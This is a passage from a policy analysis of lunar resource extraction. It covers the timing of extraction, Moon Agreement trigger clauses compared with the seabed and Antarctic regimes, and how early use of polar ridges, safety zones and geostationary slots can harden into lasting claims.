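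### Why the Moon is a harder case

The input-output calculation assumes that all 400 industries already exist. Builders on the Moon would have to reproduce enough of that network for industry there to sustain itself before a yearly doubling time could apply.

One of Binder's replies to sceptics also works poorly in space. He argues that if machines could do 19 tasks in 20, the people freed from those 19 could all move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a strong point on Earth, but the Moon has no existing workforce to move, and every extra worker needs a rocket, air and somewhere to live. Operators on Earth could do some of the remaining work by remote control, but probably not the delicate repairs.

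Energy is another difficulty. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because power stations take longer than other equipment to produce enough to replace themselves. A lunar industry could not burn coal or gas while it built its solar panels. Except at a few high polar sites, those panels would also be in darkness for about two weeks at a time.

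An industrial explosion on Earth might not create much demand for space resources at first. Binder puts mining at about 1 per cent of output, so large increases in its cost would barely slow growth, and he expects Earth to have enough minerals for a far larger economy. Some rare metals might be exceptions. The explosion would affect space mostly through supply, since a much richer industry on Earth could build rockets and lunar factories cheaply and might send them up for strategic reasons as well as for profit.

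### What has been tested and what is planned

Space extraction is still limited to small experiments and prospecting. Spacecraft have returned samples from the Moon and asteroids. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. This showed that a machine can make a useful product from local material, though it used air rather than rock or ice.

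NASA wants a permanent human presence on the Moon by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). The base would be near the south pole, where craters that sunlight never reaches may hold ice. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reported in October that the first launch for the base was due by the end of the year. NASA (2026) plans to test its lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts in 2028.

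The plan has three phases. The first runs to 2029 and involves 21 landings that deliver about 4 tonnes of payload, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Life on the moon?*, and the second, from 2029 to 2032, adds 24 landings and 60 tonnes. The second phase will also bring the first power, cargo and communications systems. Under NASA's outline, people would live and work at the base from 2032, while the aviation magazine FLYING dates the third phase to 2033–2036 and includes resource extraction in it. The magazine puts the cost at $20 to 30 billion over a decade.

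Sixty tonnes is more than the total of 41 tonnes landed in Metzger and colleagues' faster model, so transport alone would not rule out a small seed industry in the 2030s. But NASA lacks equipment that can reproduce itself, and most of its payload will be ordinary base hardware. To reach the ice, NASA and its partners still have to develop vehicles that can climb down into the dark craters and out again, according to NASA's *Moon Base Architecture Users Guide* (2026). PROMISE will drill only about a metre, to find out what is there.

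The dates could easily slip. In October 2026 NASA had not yet chosen the lander for its 2028 mission, and the company scheduled to make the base's first delivery had failed in its only attempt to reach the lunar surface.

Private companies mostly act as carriers and suppliers. In November 2026, NASA made eight firms, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, eligible to compete for lunar deliveries worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Blue Origin will take PROMISE to the south pole under a contract worth at least $94 million, and other firms will supply batteries, solar arrays and wireless power equipment. These contracts give companies a reason to build reliable landers long before anyone can sell lunar ice, but they are not evidence that a market for the ice exists.

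China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and planned to send its Chang'e-7 probe to survey the south pole for ice in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*. A team led by Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, proposes testing at least one extraction technique on the Moon by 2030, such as extracting ice or oxygen from the soil, according to UA.News' *Chinese scientists propose testing lunar resource extraction technologies by 2030*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. A small plant making water, oxygen and building materials would follow by 2040, and full-scale extraction by 2050. The scientists are influential, but their proposal is not state policy. They call for a national fund to support the sector and note that China has no separate national strategy for space resources.

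### When large-scale extraction could begin

Large-scale extraction here means an industry that processes far more material than a single base needs. A plant that supplies one crew with water and oxygen would not count, even if it opened on NASA's schedule in the mid-2030s. The dates below come from simple arithmetic on the estimates above, except 2050, which is the Chinese team's target.

| Possible date | What would have to happen |
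|---|---|
| 2040–2045 | AI can do nearly all human work by about 2030. Capable robots spread within five years. By 2035 a 100-tonne factory on the Moon can make all its own parts, and it then doubles every six to twelve months, reaching about 100,000 tonnes after ten doublings |
| About 2050 | The Chinese roadmap stays on schedule, and governments keep paying until there is enough demand |
| Late 2050s or later | Pilot plants open between 2036 and 2046, as Turyshev considers credible, and wider industry takes at least another two decades |
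| 2060–2065 | AI can do nearly all human work only by about 2050, and the steps in the first row then take as long |
| No date | Lunar materials never find enough paying customers, as seabed nodules have not so far |

The earliest dates depend on several unproven steps happening in sequence, the least likely of which is a lunar factory that makes its own chips by 2035. Binder notes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so it would be unwise to rule out the earliest dates, but the middle of the century looks more likely. If treaty talks opened in 2027 and moved at the pace of earlier ones, the treaty would probably be in force in time for a mid-century industry, provided it contained usable rules. If it left the rules to a later body, as the Law of the Sea Convention did with the Mining Code, extraction could still start before they were agreed.

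## Clauses that promise rules once extraction becomes feasible

Negotiators who are not ready to write mining rules can promise to write them later. The main such promise for space is a trigger clause in the 1979 Moon Agreement, which commits its parties to set up a regime when extraction is about to become feasible. Waiting has an advantage, because people who write rules decades early may write them for the wrong industry. But the promise is useful only if somebody recognises that extraction is about to become feasible while there is still enough time to negotiate.

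### What Article 11(5) promises

The drafters postponed the regime after a long dispute about the principle behind it. Williams (2010), in *The Moon Agreement in the Current Scenarios*, recounts that the Soviet Union objected in 1973 to calling the Moon the common heritage of mankind, arguing that a heritage implies an owner and nobody could own the Moon. Argentina defended the phrase, and the Soviet Union gave way only in 1979. The phrase has little content of its own in the final text. Under Article 11(1), common heritage finds its expression in the rest of the agreement, "in particular in paragraph 5", where the parties promise to establish a regime.

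The parties to the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) "undertake to establish an international regime" for exploiting the Moon's natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Article 1 extends the agreement to every other body in the solar system except Earth.

Only the parties bear this duty, and they bear it jointly. The agreement names no body to draft the rules and sets no date for a first meeting. "Undertake to establish" sounds stronger than a duty to negotiate, but no one can force states to agree, so it would be hard to accuse a party of breach if it negotiated in good faith and the talks failed. A party that suspects another of neglecting its duties can ask for consultations under Article 15 and then for the UN Secretary-General's help. It can take the matter to court only if the other side consents.

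"Feasible" could mean that a machine can extract a resource, or that somebody can do so at a profit. Technical feasibility may be close, since a rover has already made oxygen on Mars, but extraction may never become profitable. It is also unclear whether the clause applies to each resource separately. Feasible ice mining at the lunar south pole might trigger the duty for ice alone, or for asteroid metals as well.

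The phrase "about to become" makes the clause harder to apply because it requires a forecast. Bilder (2009), in *A Legal Regime for the Mining of Helium-3on the Moon*, records one from January 2006, when the head of Energia, a Russian space company, said it planned a permanent lunar station by 2015 and industrial mining by 2020. The company would mine helium-3, a rare isotope that might one day fuel fusion reactors. Neither the station nor the mine exists. A party that had demanded talks because of that announcement would have been at least two decades early.

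Some lawyers and governments think this point has been reached. *Relaunching the Moon Agreement*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, concluded from recent developments that exploitation was about to become feasible. Belgium and Greece were more cautious in their 2019 paper for the United Nations, writing that current developments "may be interpreted as meeting the condition". The parties to the agreement, including Belgium, have not opened talks on the promised rules.

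Nobody is responsible for deciding when extraction has become feasible. Article 11(6) requires parties to tell the Secretary-General, the public and scientists about any resources they discover, to help set up the regime. It doesn't give the Secretary-General the power to make that decision.

Operators might also grow large without conceding that exploitation has begun. Article 6(2) lets parties use lunar materials to support their missions in the course of scientific work. IISL's *The role of the Moon Agreement in the governance of lunar activities* notes that the American and Chinese lunar programmes both plan to sustain themselves with local resources. If the United States and China were parties, they could describe a water and oxygen plant as mission support and then enlarge it.

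### Whether mining has to wait

The agreement does not make clear whether a party may mine before the regime exists. American critics feared that it prohibited mining until then. Dula argued in *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty* (1979) that the agreement would discourage companies from exploiting space resources for profit.

The argument for an implied moratorium rests on several provisions. Article 11(3) prevents any state, company or person from owning natural resources "in place". Article 6(2) expressly permits extraction only for science and to support scientific missions. Article 11(8) requires all resource activities to be compatible with Article 6(2) and with the purposes of the future regime, which include "equitable sharing" of the benefits. If the benefits cannot be shared equitably until a regime sets the shares, commercial mining seems to have to wait for that regime.

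The argument that the Moon Agreement imposes no moratorium is stronger. In 1969, the General Assembly explicitly asked states to leave the deep seabed alone until a regime existed. The drafters of the Moon Agreement knew that resolution and wrote nothing like it. The UN space committee also recorded in 1979 its understanding that Article 7, which protects the lunar environment, was not meant to prohibit exploitation. American delegates told the UN the same year that the text imposed no moratorium. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, argues from the words "in place" that a person can own material after removing it from the ground. In practice, nobody can show that mining is nearly feasible without first building pilot plants.

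A party can therefore probably mine in the meantime if it respects the purposes in Article 11(7). Those purposes are orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and equitable sharing. The sharing must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. The text doesn't specify how to weigh one group against the other, so a company could not know what share of its income it might later owe.

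That uncertainty could affect investors in much the same way as a moratorium. Bilder expects states and companies to hesitate to spend the very large sums that lunar mining needs if there is no established legal regime. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) find that criticism of the agreement is almost entirely about the common heritage principle and its supposed effect on property, and they consider most of it unjustified. They may be right about the law, but the doubt still discourages cautious companies in the states that joined, while companies elsewhere remain free to go ahead.

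### Seventeen parties and an unused review

The United Nations' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement at the start of 2025. According to the depositary's list in the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, they are Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also lists Colombia as a party from March 2024, probably by mistake. The UN's list omits Colombia, and the Dutch entry shows the agreement taking effect for Colombia on the day of ratification, although Article 19 requires a thirty-day wait.

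Saudi Arabia was the eighteenth party to the Moon Treaty until 5 January 2024. It had given notice exactly a year earlier, as Article 20 requires, and offered no reason, according to Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. It had previously signed the Artemis Accords, whose signatories affirm that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The departure exposed a weakness in the promise to set rules once extraction becomes feasible. A party that expects to start mining can leave with a year's notice, and negotiating a regime for sharing resources has always taken longer than that.

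Article 18 required the General Assembly to consider reviewing the agreement ten years after it entered into force. The Assembly did so in 1994 and made no revisions. The parties can also call a review conference if a third of them request it and a majority agree. That conference would have to discuss how to carry out Article 11(5), taking account of new technology. With 17 parties, six would have to request the conference and nine would have to agree, so in practice nine states could decide that extraction is about to become feasible.

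In 2008, seven of the agreement's 13 parties issued the United Nations' *Joint statement on the benefits of adherence to the Agreement* to encourage other states to join. Those seven were a majority and could have called a conference on their own.

Their caution is understandable, because a regime would bind only the states that accepted it. Under Article 17, amendments likewise bind only the parties that accept them. Williams warns that amending the text could therefore leave some parties under the old version and others under the new. She would leave the text unchanged and add a separate protocol or a General Assembly resolution. Belgium and Greece similarly worried that the parties might write one regime while the wider UN committee wrote another.

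The states that matter most for mining show little interest in either. At the UN committee's legal subcommittee in April 2026, a speaker, evidently the American delegate, said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?* cites Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics at Durham University, who told the New York Times that the stakes have been too low to force a solution because nobody knows how much there is to mine on the Moon or how to extract it cheaply. In his view, the grey area suits everyone for now.

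### The seabed's two-year deadline

The 1994 Agreement on seabed mining has a far more precise clause. When a company intends to apply to mine, its government can ask the Council of the International Seabed Authority to finish the exploitation rules, which the Council must then do within two years. If it misses the deadline while an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application based on the Convention's principles and any provisional rules.

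The request starts the two-year period, so no one has to judge whether mining is feasible. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made such a request in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources, the Metals Company subsidiary it sponsors. The two years ran from 9 July 2021.

The Council scheduled extra meetings but did not finish in time. Some members thought the Council would then have to approve an application. Others answered that it had to consider an application but could still reject it, and that provisional approval would not amount to a contract to mine.

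The dispute over wording had practical consequences because of the Authority's voting rules. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. A minority of Council members could therefore let a mine go ahead.

In July 2023, after the deadline had passed, the Council set itself a new target of 2025 and stated that commercial mining should not take place without the rules. It did not settle what the clause required, and never had to, because Nauru Ocean Resources had not applied to mine. The Council missed that target too, and by then the Metals Company had turned to the United States for approval.

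Nauru's request shows that one small state can make a large organisation work to a deadline, but that a deadline achieves little when members disagree about whether the activity should happen at all. Governments that opposed mining had a reason to help write the rules, because missing the deadline might have let a mine start without them. But they could also dispute the consequences of missing it, and several began calling for a pause or moratorium in 2022.

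### Antarctica, from licences to a ban

The Antarctic Treaty states began discussing how to regulate mining before anyone had a mine there to protect. In 1977 they urged their nationals to refrain from mineral exploration and exploitation while the states worked towards a regime. This settled, at least politically, whether mining could go ahead in the meantime, a question the Moon Agreement leaves in doubt.

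The minerals convention adopted in 1988 would have kept Antarctica closed to mining unless states chose to open part of it. Companies could have prospected without permission, but no one could have explored an area in detail until every member of a new commission agreed to open it. A committee for that area would then have considered permits.

The convention could not enter into force unless all seven states that claim Antarctic territory ratified it. In 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused and proposed full environmental protection instead. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska that March had strengthened the campaign against mining. States had kept their voluntary restraint, so the convention's collapse did not start a rush for minerals.

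Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, which replaced the convention, prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often describe it as expiring in 2048. From January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any state with a vote in the Antarctic system may call a conference to review the Protocol. Even then, the ban continues unless a binding regime on minerals is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

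The negotiators added a way out of the ban because the United States would not accept a prohibition that a single state could preserve for ever. If a review conference adopts a change that has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A state that began this process at the first opportunity could not lawfully mine before about 2053. This is much slower than the one-year exit from the Moon Agreement, and other states would know well in advance.

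Such a ban was easier in Antarctica because no company was earning money there and every state able to mine there joined. A similar ban in space would stop projects that several governments are already funding, so those governments would be less likely to accept it. A default ban could still work for activities that nobody has begun, such as factories that build copies of themselves.

### How much warning a trigger gives

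Suppose a clause starts negotiations when space industry reaches a fraction f of the size at which it becomes decisive. If the industry doubles every T years, it reaches the decisive size after log₂(1/f) more doublings, so the warning time W is

W = T × log₂(1/f)

At f = 1 per cent, the industry has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings. That gives about 13 years of warning if T is two years, but only 3.3 years if T is six months. The Law of the Sea Convention took about 21 years from the opening of talks to entry into force. Negotiations that long would finish in time only if T exceeded about 3.2 years, which is longer than the one to two years that seemed reasonable for an industry that can make all its own parts. Negotiations as quick as the high-seas agreement's, at seven years, would finish in time if T exceeded about 1.1 years.

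An earlier trigger helps, but less than one might expect.

| Size when the trigger fires, as a share of decisive size | Doublings left | Warning if T is 6 months | Warning if T is 1 year | Warning if T is 2 years | T needed for 21 years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 10 years | 20 years | 2.1 years |
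| 0.01% | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 13 years | 27 years | 1.6 years |

Each tenfold reduction in the threshold adds only 3.3 doublings of warning. To give 21 years of warning about an industry that doubles every six months, the trigger would have to fire 42 doublings before the industry reached the decisive size. If that size were 100,000 tonnes, the industry would weigh about 23 milligrams, roughly the weight of a grain of rice, when the trigger fired.

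A 100-tonne seed factory would already be at 0.1 per cent of 100,000 tonnes when it began to grow, so a trigger based on size could give at most about ten doublings of warning before the factory reached 100,000 tonnes. Any earlier warning would have to come from an event before growth starts. If the doubling time T is six months, ten doublings take only five years, and a 21-year negotiation would have to begin 16 years before the factory started growing.

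The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but real growth could be slower or faster. A young industry might stay at about the same size for years before it could make its own electronics, which would give negotiators more time. Growth might also speed up as the industry improved. If the first half of the doublings in the hundredfold expansion took two years each and the rest took six months each, warning time would fall from about 13 years to 8.3. A government could also skip several doublings by landing a large fleet of machines from Earth.

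Nobody knows the decisive size in advance, either. If it turned out to be a tenth of what the drafters had assumed, a trigger set at 1 per cent of the assumed size would fire at 10 per cent of the real one, and half of the warning time would be lost. Disputes over whether the threshold had been reached would use up some of the rest, and a vague trigger such as "about to become feasible" invites such disputes.

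### What a workable clause needs

The existing clauses differ most in who can act and in what happens if talks fail.

| Clause | Event | Who decides | Deadline for rules | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement, Article 11(5) | Exploitation "about to become feasible" | Nobody named; a majority of parties can call a review conference | None | Unclear, though parties can probably mine |
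| Seabed two-year rule | A government's request | Any member state whose company intends to apply | Two years | The Council must consider pending applications, and members dispute whether it must approve them |
| Madrid Protocol, Article 25 | A request for review, from 2048 | Any state with a vote in the Antarctic system | None | The ban continues, with a slow exit |

Tying the clause to an observable event saves time because states don't have to debate whether it has happened. For private mining, an application for a national licence would be a good choice. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already obliges governments to authorise their companies' space activities, so the government would have the application on file, probably years before the equipment left Earth. A government's own mission may need no licence, so the clause would also have to cover official decisions to fund an extraction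 plant. A fixed date would be simpler still because it would leave nothing to interpret, but it might come too early or too late.

The power to start talks should belong to a named official or to a small number of states. If everyone had to agree that the event had occurred, a state that expected to mine first could delay the talks by disagreeing. Nauru's request, the only one of these triggers anyone has used, needed nobody's consent.

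A deadline has to fit within the warning time. A two-year deadline would fit even if industry doubled every six months, provided that the trigger was set at 1 per cent of the decisive size or lower. Negotiators are unlikely to write a complete regime in two years, so they would need to agree on much of it before the trigger or settle for something simpler.

The default probably matters most, because it determines which side loses more if the talks fail. A company that is ready to start loses little from a stalemate if mining may go ahead without rules, while opponents of mining can wait if it stays prohibited, as some governments do in the seabed talks. An interim arrangement could allow limited extraction under temporary permits and hold back part of the income until states agreed on shares. Both sides would then have something to gain from a permanent settlement. The drafters would have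 to define the terms in advance, since members of the Authority could not agree on what their default meant even after the deadline had passed.

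## How early use becomes a lasting claim

If extraction begins before states agree on how to allocate resources, some operators will already be at work when negotiators meet. The third premise of the argument about timing is that a later agreement cannot easily undo what those operators have taken or occupied. A weaker version of the premise is only that early use shapes the rules that follow. This version can be tested against past cases, but nobody has yet seen a fast-growing industry try to keep its lead in space.

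### Four ways in which early use can last

A change is physically irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier condition, however much they spend. When Apollo 12 landed in 1969, its exhaust blew away several tonnes of lunar soil, and some of the finest dust left the Moon, according to *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021). That loss is permanent, but it gave the United States no advantage and created no obstacle for later negotiators.

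Physical occupation of a site can be quite reversible. A dead lander on a crater rim still belongs to whoever launched it, so a later arrival who wants the spot needs the owner's permission to move it. But the owner gains nothing from the wreck, and a rover could drag it away once the two sides agreed.

A company can gain a first-mover advantage without landing anything. For example, one that maps polar ice from orbit and keeps the map secret will choose better landing sites than its rivals until they make their own maps.

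A locked-in practice is usually also a fact on the ground, but it is locked in because everyone has adapted to it. Suppose every lunar base used the same clumsy connector for its power cables. Even if the firm that designed it had gone bankrupt long ago and engineers could replace every connector, no base would want to switch first.

The remedies also differ. States can pay someone to remove a lander, require a company to publish its map, or set a date for everyone to change connectors. But once a company has mined ice and burned it as fuel, states can only share out the proceeds.

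### How little of the Moon is well lit

The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so at the poles the Sun stays close to the horizon all year. A high enough ridge can be in sunlight almost continuously. Astronomers call these ridges peaks of eternal light, although even the best have some darkness.

Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016), in *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, put the total area of the peaks at about one square kilometre, and their 2021 paper puts it at a few. The Moon's surface covers 38 million square kilometres, so on the smaller estimate the peaks make up about one part in 38 million. (The 2016 paper gives a hundredth of a billionth, which is too small by a factor of more than two thousand.)

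The south pole, where both the United States and China plan to go, has less of this sunlit ground than the north. The patches there that get sunlight more than 70 per cent of the time cover only a few hundred square metres each. But ten metres above the surface, an area of 200 by 500 metres gets sunlight more than 90 per cent of the time.

Taller towers would enlarge the usable area further, which is a good reason to doubt that sunlight will stay quite so scarce. But they would also give operators a new way to get in one another's way. On level ground at the pole, the Sun never stands more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon, so an array of solar panels 10 metres high casts a shadow of at least

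10 m ÷ tan 1.5° ≈ 380 m

An array 100 metres high would cast a shadow almost 4 kilometres long, which would sweep through a full circle every month as the Sun moves round the horizon.

The peaks are valuable partly because they overlook dark craters that may hold ice. These craters, called cold traps, cover about 0.1 per cent of the Moon, and instruments have found signs of surface ice in only 3.5 per cent of them. Well-lit ground is even scarcer, so whoever occupied a ridge could have considerable influence over a mine in the crater below. In *Concentrated Resources on the Moon*, Elvis (2023) told the UN space committee that most lunar resources are similarly concentrated, typically in about a dozen sites a few kilometres across.

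### How an antenna could close a ridge

Elvis and colleagues describe how a state could control one of the peaks without claiming to own it. The state would install a radio telescope to watch the Sun at wavelengths longer than 10 metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. The telescope would be little more than a wire, at least 100 metres long so that it could tell roughly where a signal came from. A small rover could unspool it along the ridge and hang it from posts. The peaks would suit the telescope because they offer an almost unbroken view of the Sun, and continuous data are easier to analyse.

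The telescope's wire would pick up interference from any electrical equipment nearby, and a passing rover could knock over its posts. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, equipment on the Moon must be open to visitors from other states on a reciprocal basis. But visitors have to give notice, so that the two sides can consult and take "maximum precautions" to avoid disturbing normal operations. Since any visitor who came close would disturb the telescope, the state that built it could cite the treaty when asking others to stay away.

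Article IX strengthens the position of whoever arrives first. A state must consult others before going ahead with an activity if it has reason to believe the activity could harmfully interfere with their peaceful activities. Before one state builds an antenna on a ridge, rivals who want the ridge can request consultations. Once the antenna is up, the rivals must consult that state if they have reason to believe their own plans could harmfully interfere with it.

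Elvis and colleagues call the result "quasi-property" and think it would provide everything that matters about ownership. That overstates the legal protection. Article IX requires a newcomer to consult but not to obtain consent, so the newcomer could consult and then drive up the ridge anyway. In practice, few governments would want to be known for wrecking a working observatory, and they might have to pay for the damage. The treaty also provides no tribunal that could order either side to give way.

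A state might use science as a pretext, and courts can sometimes detect that. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for scientific purposes and ordered it to stop. Elvis and colleagues propose two informal tests for lunar experiments: whether the impact is proportionate to the scientific aim, and whether the operator has taken reasonable steps to avoid shutting others out. These would catch a crude sham, but the solar telescope would probably pass both because it would do real science with a single wire. The same is true of the ring of solar panels and cables that they imagine in their 2021 paper. An operator could say it needed the equipment for power, while a rover could not cross the ring without damaging it. (They add that a rover with legs might step over the cables.)

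No state has tried any of this, so the example shows only that the treaty leaves room for it. It also shows that a single small lander could be enough to occupy a ridge that a later mining industry needed for its power supply.

### Safety zones

Ordinary landings give operators a less contrived reason to keep others away. A lander can miss its target by a few hundred metres, and its exhaust throws rock and dust at anything nearby. Elvis and colleagues cite a NASA recommendation to land at least two kilometres from existing equipment. A circle of that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres, more than the combined area of all the peaks. Better navigation will reduce the risk of a collision, but heavier landers will blow out more debris unless someone builds landing pads. A newcomer could still land outside the circle and send in a rover, though the rover would carry far less equipment than the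 lander.

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) formalizes such distances as safety zones, each defined as the area where an operation, or something going wrong with it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The state responsible announces the zone, and other signatories commit to give notice and coordinate before working inside it. The zone's size should be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles, and the zone ends when the operation does. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of the Moon.

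O'Brien accepts that companies may extract resources, but argues that excluding others from a site is appropriation, whatever it is called. The Accords set no maximum size or time limit for a zone, so an operator could declare one over an entire dark crater and keep it until the ice was gone. He would add one sentence requiring operators to share access to the resources inside the zone.

Osada replies that the zones only provide advance notice and prevent interference. He compares them with the safety zones that coastal states may set up around oil rigs under the Law of the Sea Convention. Some of those states extend their jurisdiction over the zones and punish ships that enter without permission. The Accords give nobody that power, and Osada regards their zones as precautionary areas that fit the purpose of Article IX.

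Osada reads the text more accurately, because it allows a state to enter if it gives notice and coordinates. But the comparison with oil rigs also supports O'Brien, since those zones normally extend no more than 500 metres and lunar ones have no such limit. *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'* reports that the signatories, by then more than 60, had still not settled how large a zone could be. Coordinating with a mine that works around the clock might mean waiting for years. American practice already includes a stricter kind of zone. In 2013 Bigelow Aerospace obtained a favourable government review of its plans for a lunar habitat, which included a zone that other American companies could not enter.

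The rule that zones are temporary also protects latecomers less than it seems to. An ice mine may operate until there is no ice left to share, and a solar power station on a well-lit ridge may never shut down, because the operator can keep replacing worn-out panels.

### First come, first served in geostationary orbit

Geostationary orbit is the nearest thing to a historical test of whether early use becomes a lasting claim. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay over one spot and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. States have shared out this orbit since the 1960s under the same ban on appropriation that covers the Moon.

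Geostationary orbit has plenty of physical room, but radio interference limits how many satellites can use it. Satellites that serve the same region on the same frequencies usually need to be about two degrees apart, or roughly 1,500 kilometres. That leaves about 180 such positions around the whole orbit, and far fewer above any one continent.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has handled most of these positions in order of application. A government files for the position and frequencies that it or one of its companies wants. Governments that file later must coordinate with earlier filers and avoid interfering with their satellites. Once the satellite is operating and the ITU has entered it in the master register, other users have to respect its use of that position and those frequencies.

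None of this confers legal ownership. In 1979 governments resolved that registration should give no country permanent priority. But operators can replace an ageing satellite with a new one at the same position. Many have done so for decades, so the first users have acquired something close to a permanent right, although no one granted it.

Several countries beneath the geostationary orbit objected early. They adopted the Bogotá Declaration on 3 December 1976, according to JAXA's *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976). The Denver Journal of International Law and Policy's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* lists Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire as the states behind it, with Brazil as an observer. The seven states claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their territory, arguing that the orbit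 was a natural resource produced by the Earth's gravity and that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty did not clearly apply to it because no treaty defined outer space. They considered the parts above the open sea common heritage.

The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, quotes a description of the equatorial states' declaration as a "counterpoise" to de facto appropriation by technologically advanced states. The equatorial states also told an ITU conference that satellites above them needed their permission. Governments with space programmes, and other parties to the Outer Space Treaty, vigorously rejected the claim. Indonesia fared no better, although it had launched a satellite into geostationary orbit in July 1976. The United States had many more satellites there and kept its positions without claiming sovereignty.

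Giving priority to early filings also encouraged people to file for satellites they might never build. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people, began filing for 16 positions in 1988. After other users objected, it kept six and offered to lease them to foreign operators. In *Equitable Access To Space*, Oberst (2002) wrote that the ITU's procedures had obviously failed to keep up with a flood of such "paper satellites". In 1997, the ITU had begun asking for evidence that projects were real, such as contracts to build and launch the satellite. It also cancels filings that nobody brings into use within a set period, now seven years. Elvis and colleagues note a similar condition in the water law of the American West, where the first user of a stream could claim its water only by putting it to "beneficial use". Rules like these deter hoarding, but they don't help a country that cannot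 yet afford a satellite.

Poorer countries got further by asking the ITU to reserve positions. Conferences in 1977 and 1983 shared out positions and channels for television satellites country by country. In 1988 another conference gave every member state at least one position for communications satellites serving its own territory, whether or not it could launch one. However, this plan mostly covered frequency bands that few satellites were using. In the busiest commercial bands, governments kept the first-come, first-served system, and existing users kept their places.

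This is good evidence for the modest version of the premise. Governments adopted the 1988 plan, which divided what the early users had left, 23 years after the first commercial geostationary satellite went up in 1965. Latecomers still got a share because a retired satellite can leave its position free for another, and because engineers kept making new frequency bands usable. Lunar ridges can also be reused when an occupant leaves, and taller towers might be a rough equivalent of new bands. An ice deposit has neither property, since it doesn't refill when the miner leaves.

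### Antarctica, where activity stopped counting

The Antarctic Treaty shows how states can stop early use from becoming a claim. Under the traditional law on acquiring territory, effective occupation could strengthen a title, so each new station could threaten another state's claim. Article IV removed that threat by providing that nothing done while the treaty is in force can support a claim, weaken one or "create any rights of sovereignty" (United Nations, 1961). It also bars new claims.

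Article IV preserved existing claims, and the United States and Russia, which have made no formal claims, each kept what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim". But Britain could now tolerate an Argentine base in territory that both countries claimed, because under the article the base could not strengthen Argentina's case or weaken Britain's.

Governments have acted as though presence has value. Argentina flew an Argentine woman to its Esperanza base, where in 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the birth did nothing for Argentina's claim. Argentina presumably valued it as a symbol, and perhaps as insurance in case the treaty ever ended.

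Countries also still gain influence by being active in Antarctica. A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty can vote at its meetings only while it conducts substantial research on the continent, for example by running a station. China opened its first station in 1985 and gained a vote the same year, on equal terms with countries that had been there since the 1950s. Such a rule rewards states for being present but gives little extra to those that arrived first. The voting states may also inspect any station at any time, without the advance notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires on the Moon. A state would find it harder to keep others off a lunar ridge if the same inspection rule applied there.

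Nobody has ever mined Antarctica commercially, so Article IV has not had to deal with a mine that was using up what others wanted.

### When early use becomes an entitlement

Early use seems to become a lasting claim when the rules protect existing activities from newcomers and let operators renew them indefinitely. Both conditions held in geostationary orbit, so a formal ban on ownership made little practical difference. Sometimes negotiators grant the claim deliberately, as they did when they gave pioneer investors priority on the seabed. Law has prevented early use from creating a claim when states agreed to this in advance, before anyone had profits to defend.

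The Outer Space Treaty does part of what Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does, by denying that use or occupation can give a state title to the Moon. But it does not rule out giving early users preference when states later allocate sites, and its rules on interference tend to favour whoever is already operating. Early users could therefore gain a lasting hold on the peaks of eternal light, as they did on geostationary orbit, and latecomers would not even have a register in which to reserve a place.

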